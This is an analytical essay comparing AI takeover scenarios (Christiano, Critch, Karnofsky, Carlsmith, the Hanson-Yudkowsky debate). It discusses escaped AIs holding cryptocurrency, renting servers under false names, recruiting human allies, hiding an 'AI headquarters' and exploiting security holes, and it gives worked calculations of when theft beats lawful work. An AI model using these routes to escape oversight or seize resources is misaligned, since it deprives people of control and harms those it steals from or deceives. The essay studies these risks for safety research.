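Christiano's corporations at first earn profits by giving consumers something of value, but eventually, he writes, profit mostly means "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". This follows from his argument about measurement. A dollar from extortion raises profit as much as a dollar from a sale, so a system trained to raise profit has no reason to prefer the sale unless it expects a penalty, and it has less reason to expect one as it gets better at deceiving regulators. Sable, by contrast, steals first and later earns some of its money by freelance work.

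The researcher Carl Shulman raised a more serious objection on the forum LessWrong, where Christiano (2019) posted *What failure looks like*. He argued that Christiano's wording misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in the scenarios. By that stage, Shulman wrote, any army worth having would be robotic. If AI systems with bad goals came into conflict with people, they would have overwhelming military force and could take everything people owned. As evidence of the confusion, he quoted a Vox article that described the first scenario as a future of human irrelevance that did not precisely involve extinction.

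Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, but he didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I. Developers could probably train AI systems to avoid killing people, for example by rewarding them for actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. When society first went off course, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would involve facts too complicated for people to follow.

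Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how a system trained in this way might tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failures, in which developers had solved enough of the problem to prevent anything so blatant for a long "subjective" time, measured by how much fast-thinking AI systems get done. He still expected a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things went wrong. He accepted that Part I was misleading in one sense, since the period it describes might look very short to an outsider. He had concentrated on that period because it was people's last chance to prevent the disaster.

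Christiano and Shulman agree, then, that AI systems end up in control of armed force. They disagree about whether a short description should emphasise that outcome or the last chance to avoid it. For the economic route, the last chance is more informative, and up to that point Christiano's AI systems gain power through trade and the authority people give them. But Shulman's correction matters for anyone who finds the multipolar stories gentler than the fast ones, because even if AI systems can come to own the factories through lawful trade, force is what stops people from taking them back.

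The same applies to the other texts. Critch says the Production Web's facilities are "well-defended" but doesn't explain what defends them, and a civil war needs two armed sides. In his fast version, lethal drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to sign a disarmament deal. Kulveit and colleagues are more explicit. They describe governments automating the police and the military for their own reasons until protest and revolution are no longer possible, so nobody has to seize an army.

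Shulman also doubted that a long, comfortable decline was likely. If people had reasonably trustworthy AI systems, they would use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as social media feeds that maximise clicks, but if they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything. On this view, relative disempowerment would be brief and would end in either recovery or disaster. He could imagine an exception in which AI systems took over the United States and China, Japan's robot army stayed under human control, and both the AI-run and human-run states survived.

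### Would people let it happen?

None of the four writers assumes people fail to notice what is happening. Christiano expects populist reform movements but thinks they will mostly be badly directed. In his account, a state that seriously slows down falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Critch's strict countries fall behind in the same way, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people and institutions who resist to lose out to those who don't. In each case, resistance fails mainly because others refuse to join it. The stories are therefore less convincing if the most powerful countries agree to slow down together.

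In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh take too little account of resistance. Both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, but alarm about a trend can also lead people to reverse it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to displace them might organise and demand new laws well before it did.

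This is a good objection to treating gradual decline as the default. If workers strike and governments confiscate factories early, while firms still need people, the firms have to compromise or break the law, and the story of peaceful decline no longer holds. It is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička uses history to illustrate how technological change can shift direction, without claiming that AI will follow any particular precedent. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do explain why attempts to correct one system can weaken another. But they don't describe people fighting hard enough to change the outcome.

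Tobias Baumann raised a related doubt in a comment on Christiano's post. Companies already chase whatever is easy to measure, and people usually limit the harm to some degree, so he asked why AI should make it worse. Christiano answered that current machine learning mostly consists of trying things and repeating whatever works, which favours measurable goals. He agreed that AI need not work this way, so his scenario depends partly on developers not finding a better method in time.

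### How long the takeover takes

The gradual stories are not always slower than the fast ones. Sable takes three years to become a superintelligence after leaving the laboratory, and the Production Web replaces nearly all its human workers "within a few years". Alexander imagines his automated economy running for a few hundred years, and Christiano gives no dates. In his exchange with Shulman, Christiano remarked that if by 2050 civilisation had built a structure around the sun to capture its energy, people might not care much what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

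Both Alexander and Christiano think the speed of AI progress affects which story comes true. Alexander doesn't expect his own scenario, the ascended economy, because he thinks an AI will probably become superintelligent inside a laboratory before anyone can build an economy around it. He offers the scenario as what might happen if AI doesn't become superintelligent soon. Christiano writes that the faster AI improves, the less time there is to deploy it widely, and the more his expectations resemble the stereotype of a single powerful AI. He thinks the underlying problems would be much the same but would occur inside one AI laboratory, where a system doesn't need to win customers.

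| | Starts with | First money | What it buys | Laws it breaks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ascended economy** | Companies, banks and funds that people founded | Sales to people and investors' savings | Robots, mines, factories, other companies | Few if it finds loopholes; the ride-hailing app defies a ban | A few hundred years |
| **What Failure Looks Like, Part I** | Existing companies, police forces and legislatures | Ordinary profits | Influence over consumers and regulators | Perhaps none at first, then extortion and theft | No set length; a robot takeover perhaps a year after things go wrong |
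| **Production Web, 1a to 1c** | Existing companies in nearly every industry | Sales of cheap goods and services | Automated factories, materials, energy | Perhaps none until nobody can enforce them | A few years to replace most staff; no date for the end |
| **Gradual Disempowerment** | Today's economy, culture and states | Income that once went to workers | Computing infrastructure, political and cultural influence | Possibly none, and AI systems may help write them | No set length |

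## Whether the AI is deployed or must escape

AI systems start from very different positions in the fast-takeover and multipolar stories, which might explain much of the contrast between theft and trade. A deployed AI can use its owner's resources, while an escaped AI has to find its own.

### Given power or seizing it

In 2021 Martin, with Clarke's help, followed up their classification with a post about the assumptions each of the seven scenarios requires. In a fast brain-in-a-box story, people need to make only one big mistake, building the AI or releasing it. Its abilities then grow too quickly for anyone to respond. In a slow story, people work alongside misaligned systems for years, sometimes see them cause small disasters, and continue to deploy them, so the story needs a reason why nobody stops.

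The main explanation for continued deployment is competitive pressure. AI systems make money for the companies that use them and may give a country a military advantage, and the people who profit can afford to lobby against regulation. Deployment also continues because people can fix many of the early faults. In a post, Martin calls alignment "hackable" to the extent that people can correct AI systems by patching one fault after another, and considers a middling degree of hackability the most dangerous. Patches work on weaker systems, so people gain confidence and hand over more decisions, and then the patches stop working on stronger systems. If the patches had never worked, early accidents might have frightened people into stopping.

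Fast stories need little competitive pressure once the AI is loose, but they need a far more capable AI. The post compares the scenarios roughly like this:

| Scenario | Pressure to keep deploying AI | Position from which the AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Matters little after release | Almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Enough for the first release | Strong |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Strong | Never seizes power, because people hand it over |
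| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Production Web | Very strong | Strong |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Strong | Widespread use, during a crisis that weakens society |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | A race between projects | The leading project's own resources |

An AI that already runs factories and drones needs less skill to defeat people than one that starts with nothing. In the post, Martin also expects the two to need different skills. An AI that starts with nothing relies on persuasion and hacking to gain control of other people's property. An AI already established in the economy has to make good use of what it has, and robotics or biotechnology might be enough. Martin was writing about takeover in general, but the difference has an economic side, because persuasion and hacking are useful for fraud and theft, while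 robotics is useful for manufacturing.

The table also helps separate deployment from speed. The flash economy is a fast scenario, but it starts with a free software release. Even a brain-in-a-box AI might not have to escape, because its makers could release it to make money, or someone could release it for criminal or ideological reasons. Fast stories may contain more theft partly because the best-known ones are about escapes.

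It is unclear whether people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years, and the post offers an analogy for each side. After 1945, countries did not use nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war, which suggests that people can hold back from a technology they know to be catastrophic. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and emissions remain a problem. Which analogy fits better depends partly on how long the damage takes to follow the profits, and on whether it affects those who profit or everyone else.

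This also affects the economic route, though the post doesn't discuss it. If deployed AI systems openly robbed banks, the harm would be sudden and easy to attribute, and people would probably withdraw the systems. Slow stories can go on for years only if the systems mostly obey the law or hide their violations well. Some of the lawful behavior in these stories is therefore needed for the story to continue, and is weak evidence of what the systems would do if nobody could stop them.

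### What an owner provides

A deployed AI can take the lawful route because its acts count as somebody else's. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's action is attributed. If they haven't, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny this, so a company can't disown a deal made by its purchasing software just because no manager foresaw it.

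Such a rule matters more as people understand the software less. By the later stages of the Production Web, the firms' own boards can't tell what the software is doing, but the contracts it makes still bind the firms. Suppliers don't need to know the software's goals because they know which firm owes them money.

An escaped AI has nobody in that position, and it can't act as a legal person itself. Some American lawmakers want to remove any doubt about this exclusion. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as a fourth, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still lists Tennessee's bill as pending in June. According to The Regulatory Review, at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House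 of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2.

A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would prevent an AI system from being the "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company officer or director. The bill would do little to hinder the Production Web if humans stayed on company boards and approved whatever the software recommended. The word "controller" might be a greater obstacle if a court decided that software that makes every decision controls the property, regardless of who signs for it.

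When an AI manages its owner's money, the owner can still switch the AI off or spend the money on something else. How much that matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. In the Production Web, the software tries to maximise output, so the company's money already serves its goal and it has no reason to move the money out. An AI hiding a goal of its own, as in part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like*, can't spend the company's profits on that goal without deceiving somebody. It would have to embezzle money, or behave well and wait for a better chance.

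Deployed systems can also break the law without any hidden goal. In an early accident in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no revenue behind them. The factory has an owner and full legal standing, but it can reach its target more easily with a false report than with real sales. Deployment lets a system earn money honestly, but whether it does depends on how well people check it.

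### Money without a name

An escaped AI that earns or steals money has to keep it somewhere. A bank is a poor choice, because Know Your Customer rules in the United States require banks to identify their customers, and banks can halt payments or freeze accounts. Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* why cryptocurrency suits an AI better. Holding it requires only a key pair, two linked numbers that any computer can generate. The public key produces an address that can receive coins, and the private key authorises payments from that address. The network checks that a payment was authorised with the correct key, but it cannot check who or what used the key. One holder can also create as many addresses as it likes.

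Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the same argument in March 2026, writing that AI agents can't open bank accounts because they can't pass identity checks, but they can have wallets (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Coinbase had launched wallets for AI agents a month earlier, so he had a commercial interest in the claim. He is right about the wallets, but he overstates the problem for agents that have owners. Marino and Juels describe services from payment companies that let agents buy things for a customer through the customer's account. Identity checks are a much bigger obstacle for an agent with no customer behind it.

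Cryptocurrency also makes up for some of the legal protection that an escaped AI lacks. A smart contract can pay out as soon as the other side delivers, so neither side needs to trust the other or go to court. Someone selling computing power this way might not know that the buyer is an AI. Cryptocurrency also helps thieves, because a victim can't ask a bank to reverse the transfer. Clippy's first crime therefore makes sense, since it gives Clippy money that it can hold without an identity and that nobody can easily take back.

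Spending the money is harder, partly because exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers. The companies behind the main stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, can also freeze particular holdings. Every transaction is recorded on a public ledger, which investigators can sometimes use to identify who made it. Marino and Juels think an AI could avoid many of these controls by using lax exchanges, services that mix different people's coins together, or sellers who accept stablecoins directly. But some sellers check their customers' identity, so Clippy also needs stolen credentials.

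An AI can hold cryptocurrency without having escaped. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes Coinbase wallets that let agents spend money within limits the user sets, such as a maximum for each session. In 2024 an AI agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke currency, $GOAT, and promoted the currency online until its holding was worth more than $1 million. An AI that isn't given a wallet could set one up itself. The research organisation METR has tested whether models can do this as part of assessing whether they could copy themselves and survive unaided.

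### Karnofsky's two branches

In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asks how human-level AI systems that wanted to overthrow humanity could avoid being switched off, first if people create a huge number of them and then if people create only a few.

He expects the first by default, because running AI systems is profitable. His rough numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who work for Intel or Google. The company would put these copies to work on research, inventions and trading strategies, and other businesses would gradually adopt them too.

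In this branch, the systems don't need to steal money to grow, because people pay for their computers. They mostly behave themselves, which Karnofsky compares to the period before a revolution, when a rebellious population avoids doomed attacks and waits for a real opportunity. But people know where the computers are, and if the plan became obvious, they could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers.

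The systems therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and build equipment in safety. They might recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions and advice on making money, and ask them to buy land and rent servers. Because humans would officially own the headquarters, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. Alternatively, the systems could exploit security holes in the company that runs them. The company would see AI workers making money, while the same servers secretly acted as the headquarters or sent funds to outside accounts.

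In the other branch, people are cautious and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous in many ways, because the remaining computers could run vast numbers of AI workers as soon as someone put them there. He borrows Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then find some human allies and start making money to pay for more servers. The operation could look like a group of people running a trading firm.

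His footnotes explain how an AI could rent a server. Customers don't have to appear in person, so an AI could pose as one. It could sign the agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, as long as the other parties were willing to deal with it.

In both branches, AI systems earn money and break the law, but in a different order. When people have deployed few AI systems, the crime comes first, because the AI needs computers before it can earn anything. When people have deployed many, years of paid work can come first, and the crime comes when the systems try to acquire property that their owners can't take away. In either case, much of the money comes from trading and other work that would be legal if a person did it.

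The cautious branch also depends on poor computer security. Karnofsky says we should worry about any AI that can find enough security holes to get free, and in 2022 he believed such holes were common. His argument supports combining slow deployment with much better security, and gives little support to deploying faster.

### When theft pays

A small calculation can make the effect of the starting position clearer. None of these writers gives it, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an AI controls wealth W and could earn L lawfully over the next month. It could instead attempt a theft that would bring in G, with a probability q of success. If the theft fails, the AI loses everything. On average, stealing leaves it with q(W + G), and working leaves it with W + L. Theft pays when

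q(W + G) > W + L

Suppose a theft would bring in $5 million and has an even chance of success. One possible thief is a firm managed by AI that has $10 million in the bank and lawfully earns $1 million a month. The other is an escaped AI with no money, whose 100 copies can each earn $20 an hour, day and night, for 30 days.

| | Firm run by an AI | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth (W) | $10m | $0 |
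| Lawful earnings in 30 days (L) | $1m | $1.44m |
| Average result of theft | $7.5m | $2.5m |
| Result of lawful work | $11m | $1.44m |
| Better choice | Work | Theft |

Neither AI cares about the law, and they face the same odds and the same prize. But because the firm has something to lose, it would need a 73% chance of success before the theft was worth trying, whereas the escaped AI needs only 29%. With a 50% chance of success, the firm would still steal if the prize were more than $12 million.

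If the escaped AI's theft succeeds, it has $5 million, and the same calculation now favors honest work. Attempting a second theft of the same size would leave it with $5 million on average, while honest work would leave it with $6.44 million. It should therefore stop after one success and become a law-abiding business. Sable partly follows this path when it takes up freelance work. People who discovered such an AI late might see a respectable business and never learn that it began with a theft.

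If the escaped AI could wait 53 days instead of 30, its copies would earn slightly more than $2.5 million, and honest work would be the better option. But an AI in as much of a hurry as Clippy can't wait that long.

The calculation assumes that an AI with no money has nothing to lose, but a failed theft might lead people to find it and delete every copy. If the AI valued its freedom at $3 million, that would count as wealth, and honest work would come out ahead, at $4.44 million to $4 million. Honest work is also risky for an AI in hiding, though, because each new client or payment service could discover the false name, so the expected earnings from that work should be lower. The calculation also ignores the cost of running 100 copies and the effect of wages falling as people deploy more AI workers. Lower wages would make honest work less attractive to an escaped AI in the branch that Karnofsky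 expects.

An AI may also need a fixed amount of money by a certain date. If it needed $4 million by the end of the month, honest work could not provide it, but theft would have an even chance of doing so. Comparing averages hides this difference, because $1.44 million counts as more than a quarter of $5 million even if the plan would fail with $1.44 million just as it would with nothing.

The biggest simplification is treating the firm's money as the AI's own. That suits the Production Web, where the software's goal is to increase the firm's output. But a deployed AI with a hidden goal gains nothing from lawful earnings, because they go to its owner. All it has to lose by getting caught is its access and the opportunities that access might bring later. If those are valuable, it behaves like Karnofsky's patient revolutionaries. If it expects its owner to replace it next month, it has almost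 nothing to lose and might steal from the firm, even if the firm is rich.

### Carlsmith's account of the same choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith thinks people, including himself in earlier work, have often left this idea too vague. An AI with a reason to seek power might have better reasons not to, so he compares its best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power that people didn't intend it to have, with its best alternative.

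Four things then affect whether the AI goes rogue. Satisfaction is how much it likes its best alternative to going rogue, and ambition is how much it wants what it would gain by doing so. Inhibition is how much it dislikes the steps it would have to take, such as lying or stealing. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she'll have to leave the country and live under another name, so the money is worth less to her than $10 million earned honestly. If she fails, she might go to prison, or the hack might just not work. She may also think stealing is wrong. He doesn't say what she should do, because the answer depends on how strongly she feels about each of these.

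Three of Carlsmith's factors have rough equivalents in the invented sum. Satisfaction corresponds to W + L, ambition to the appeal of W + G, and failure aversion to the loss of W. The sum leaves out inhibition. An AI that strongly disliked stealing might keep doing freelance work even when theft paid much better, so whether its developers had succeeded in giving it that dislike would matter more than how much money it had. Carlsmith does not assume that an AI calculates averages exactly. He also notes that his factors may not separate neatly, since someone might refuse an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy, even if the option itself was unobjectionable.

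These arguments apply only if the AI can make and carry out plans, and cares about results far enough ahead for the gains to be useful. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers would help in principle, but it may not have time to hack into them. Hurry therefore leads to theft only up to a point. An AI with a month might steal because honest work is too slow, but an AI with ten minutes might have time for neither.

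Carlsmith thinks older writing about AI risk could skip most of this analysis because it concentrated on an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed needn't worry about failing, and it has so many ways to succeed that it can probably find one its inhibitions allow. The only remaining question is whether it wants what it would gain. Similarly, as q approaches 1 in the inequality, W cancels from both sides and theft is worthwhile whenever G is larger than L. A large business with everything to lose is then no more restrained than a fugitive, so a big enough lead over everyone else could undo the good behaviour that deployment encourages.

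For weaker systems, Carlsmith wants people to combine several partial safeguards, much as societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Among other things, he suggests improving the AI's best honest alternative. Some scholars make a similar case for giving AI agents a limited legal status like a corporation's. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes their argument that such a status could encourage agents to be productive and safe. It also describes the opposing argument, that legal status would let AI systems build up resources and power within the law, and doesn't take a side.

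The inequality shows why both arguments can be right. An AI that could own an account and enforce a contract would have larger lawful earnings and more to lose, so it would have less reason to steal. It would also get rich faster, which is how people lose control in the multipolar stories. Banning AI ownership would slow lawful accumulation, but an AI with no savings and no lawful income does better by stealing whenever its chance of success is above zero. Neither policy would do much about an AI that had already escaped, because it would have to reveal itself to claim an account and would ignore a ban on owning property.

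## How far the AI is ahead

A big enough lead over everyone else could make theft safe even for an AI with customers, savings and a legal owner. But the lead should also make the AI better at earning money honestly, so it is not obvious whether it would make theft more or less likely.

The **capability gap** is how far the leading AI exceeds its human and AI opponents in the skills that matter for gaining and keeping power. Its effect on the economic route depends on its size and on whether the AI is as far ahead in earning as in stealing.

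### What counts as a big lead

*Superintelligence 8* explains that an AI meets Bostrom's test for a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else. To pass for hacking, it would have to outdo all the world's security teams, criminal gangs and intelligence agencies combined, along with all the software they use, rather than just any single security expert.

The rest of civilisation includes other AI systems. If one company's AI becomes the best hacker in the world and a rival releases an equally good one a month later, neither AI has the superpower, even though the first is as capable as before.

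Bostrom also describes a much lower threshold for a patient, careful decision-maker with no opponents. He thinks people are already intelligent enough to pass it, and that such a decision-maker could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. On this account, an AI needs a large lead mainly because others would resist it, so a smaller lead would be enough if they resisted late or not at all.

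### Why a big lead might end trade

Some writers conclude that an AI far enough ahead would have no use for trade. The pieces of this argument are in Yudkowsky's half of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, published as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly making itself smarter. Put together, the argument runs like this:

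1. An AI that is far more intelligent than people will also be far more powerful.
2. It can make or do whatever it needs with little or no human help.
3. People can't stop it from taking things or punish it afterwards.
4. It values the extra resources more than anything it would lose by taking them, including people's welfare.
5. It therefore takes what it wants instead of trading for it.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before there were humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to people as people relate to mice, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation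 of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but it doesn't control what mice do. An AI with that kind of advantage might be much more intelligent than people and still have to buy its electricity from them.

A participant in the reading group argued similarly that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but had few of our abilities, because most of our power comes from knowledge built up over generations. Another participant objected that even those early people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Davis's objection is strong against the claim that intelligence automatically brings power, but it is less reassuring about an AI that starts with everything people have written down. The first participant accepted that such an AI could become extremely powerful.

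David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is an objection to the claim that an AI would need little human help. The law holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 circuits or assemble 100 machines, while a person can design one circuit or assemble one machine. Assembling a machine takes the AI 36 seconds, enough time to design ten circuits. If the person assembles the machine in exchange for five circuits, the person gets five times as many circuits as an hour of designing would produce, and the AI gets a machine for 18 seconds of work instead of 36.

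Yudkowsky thinks the law of comparative advantage fails here. He points out that if it always held, nobody would be unemployed. People are unemployed partly because employers would have to train, supervise and trust them, and check their work. In the example, the AI saves 18 seconds. If it needs longer than that to explain the job and inspect the machine, it will do better alone. If it were a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would save 18 thousandths of a second, which is too little time to explain a job.

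Ricardo's law also compares trading only with working alone, but an AI that could overpower the person might take the workshop and the materials. Yudkowsky illustrated the choice with made-up payoffs of 10 for sharing technology with others and 1,000 for taking over the universe, and said that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would obviously choose the 1,000. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself as being in a total war would fight instead of trading, but he complained that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly". He later asked why an AI not specially designed to be friendly should be completely selfish.

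Yudkowsky accepts that technology can make an AI able to take over without determining whether it will. He thinks some possible minds could take over but would leave people alone. So even if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful, the argument for catastrophe still depends on the claim about what it values, and a bigger lead doesn't make that claim more likely.

### One project against the whole economy

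Most of the 2008 debate was about whether any project could get so far ahead. Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that one AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Both had in mind programs that people wrote largely by hand, since the debate was well before today's language models.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It keeps its inventions to itself and uses each one to improve the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. UberTool takes over quickly and alone, as the AI does in a fast-takeover story, but by underselling everyone and without having to break the law.

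The closest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in the early 1960s that better computer tools could help people build still better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few brilliant ideas. Those improvements usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.

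He made the same point about whole economies. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups that trade are improving too and remain far ahead because they draw on a worldwide division of labour. A secret project would have to outperform all the trading groups without their help.

Yudkowsky answered that AI systems are bad at sharing what they learn. Even two AIs with the same design each form their own concept of an apple, so their thoughts about it are effectively in different languages. Sharing would be harder between AIs with different designs. Improvements therefore tend to stay inside the system that makes them, where they can speed up the next improvement. Passing them to a human brain, which nobody designed to be upgraded, would be harder still. He therefore thought that even if many AIs managed to trade with one another, people would be like "a country that no one can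 invest in".

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was looking at researchers, who like to try new designs, and not at commercial software makers, who have customers and good reasons to follow common standards. He distinguished an AI's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the detailed knowledge it contains. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and companies share much of it, the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead of the others. Even twenty deep insights about architecture, each doubling a system's abilities, would multiply them only about a million times, which he thought was far from enough.

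Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI's ability would have to grow for it to take over. Hanson measured ability as the total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. By that measure, an AI able to take over a world of about ten billion people would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, and it would start out less capable than one. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth by more than twenty factors of ten in about a week. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of slower progress, then growth of between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach nanotechnology.

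Yudkowsky also doubted that abilities add up the way Hanson's measure requires. Four chimpanzees are not equal to one human, and ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. Bostrom's test has the same problem, because an AI must exceed everyone's combined abilities to pass it, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The test would be extremely hard to pass if ten billion people amount to ten billion times one person, but much easier if large groups mostly repeat each other's work.

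*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, adds a further doubt about runaway growth. It starts from Bostrom's idea that progress depends on how much ability goes into improving a system and on the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Even an AI that wanted only to become smarter might get stuck if the tasks that make up useful intelligence are recalcitrant enough. Some of those tasks may well be more recalcitrant than others. An AI could then improve quickly at one skill and slowly at another, and there would be no single answer to whether it would race ahead in general.

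Hanson and Yudkowsky imply different ways for an AI to get resources. If Hanson is right, a leading project needs suppliers, customers and other people's improvements, so it has to trade throughout, and its suppliers share in its success. If Yudkowsky is right, the AI may need only one large injection of computing power. He describes a system running on a thousand processors that calculates it would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. To avoid the delay, it takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet.

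Yudkowsky then mentions that the AI may have legal ways to get the same computing power. It might invent a product with almost unlimited demand, rent a huge number of computers, and use only half of them to cover its expenses, leaving the rest for self-improvement. He doesn't dwell on the difference, because either method would speed up the AI's self-improvement. But outsiders would see thousands of people losing control of their machines if the AI hijacked computers, and an extremely successful start-up if it rented them.

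Yudkowsky allowed that the takeoff could last two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, everyone else would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Somebody would have to pay for hardware and electricity over that time, so a project with steady income or a rich owner is more plausible than one funded by a single theft.

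### A better thief is often a better trader

Suppose Yudkowsky is right and one AI pulls far ahead. The invented firm from the previous section had $10 million, could earn $1 million in a month, and could attempt a theft worth $5 million. With a 50% chance of success, it did better by working. If its lead raises that chance to 99%, it does better by stealing, which leaves it with $14.85 million on average, against $11 million from working.

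In that calculation, the AI gets better at theft but not at business. An AI that can steal with 99% success ought to be better at ordinary work as well. If it could earn $5 million in the month, working would leave it with $15 million, and it would be slightly better off than if it stole.

An AI with many copies might not have to choose between working and stealing, because different copies could do each. It would then have $15 million at stake and a 99% chance of adding $5 million, for an average of $19.8 million. At those odds, the theft is worth trying for any firm with less than $495 million to lose. With a 99.9% chance of success, the limit is almost $5 billion.

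A large lead therefore has two opposing effects. It raises the AI's honest income, which gives the AI more to lose by stealing, but it also makes that loss less likely. Once the lead has removed much of the risk that deterred theft, whether the AI steals depends on how much it still stands to gain. A firm earning billions, for example, might not bother to steal $5 million.

The danger also returns if the AI steals repeatedly. If each theft has a 99% chance of success, an AI that steals once a day will more likely than not have failed at least once by the 69th day. A business that sells something people want can make thousands of sales without that risk. A far superior AI that wanted steady growth and wasn't in a hurry would have a practical reason to prefer selling to stealing.

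### What agents can earn

How the two effects balance depends on whether real AI systems are improving faster at business or at theft. The best evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI puts the median project at around 11.5 hours and $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. It succeeds only if human evaluators judge the result at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

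When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of three newer models, reached 15.8%. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave 16.1% for the same model and put the total value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. These figures allow a rough estimate of what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid only for work that matched the professional's.

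| Model | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | About $38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | About $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | About $95 |

The last column assumes that the projects each model completes are worth the average amount. An agent that spent its whole budget every time would at best break even. Most projects cost less than the budget, so the agents would do somewhat better, and they could improve further by choosing only jobs they were good at. An escaped AI running on other people's machines would not pay its own running costs.

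These numbers also help to check the previous section's assumption that each of the escaped AI's 100 copies earned $20 an hour. The freelancers in the index earned about $24 an hour. The agents could take up to 24 hours on a project, and a copy of Fable 5 that used all 24 would earn about $4 an hour. In a month, 100 copies would then make about $284,000 instead of $1.44 million, and the $5 million theft would need about a 6% chance of success to beat honest work, instead of 29%. If each project took five hours, the copies would earn $19 an hour, close to the original figure.

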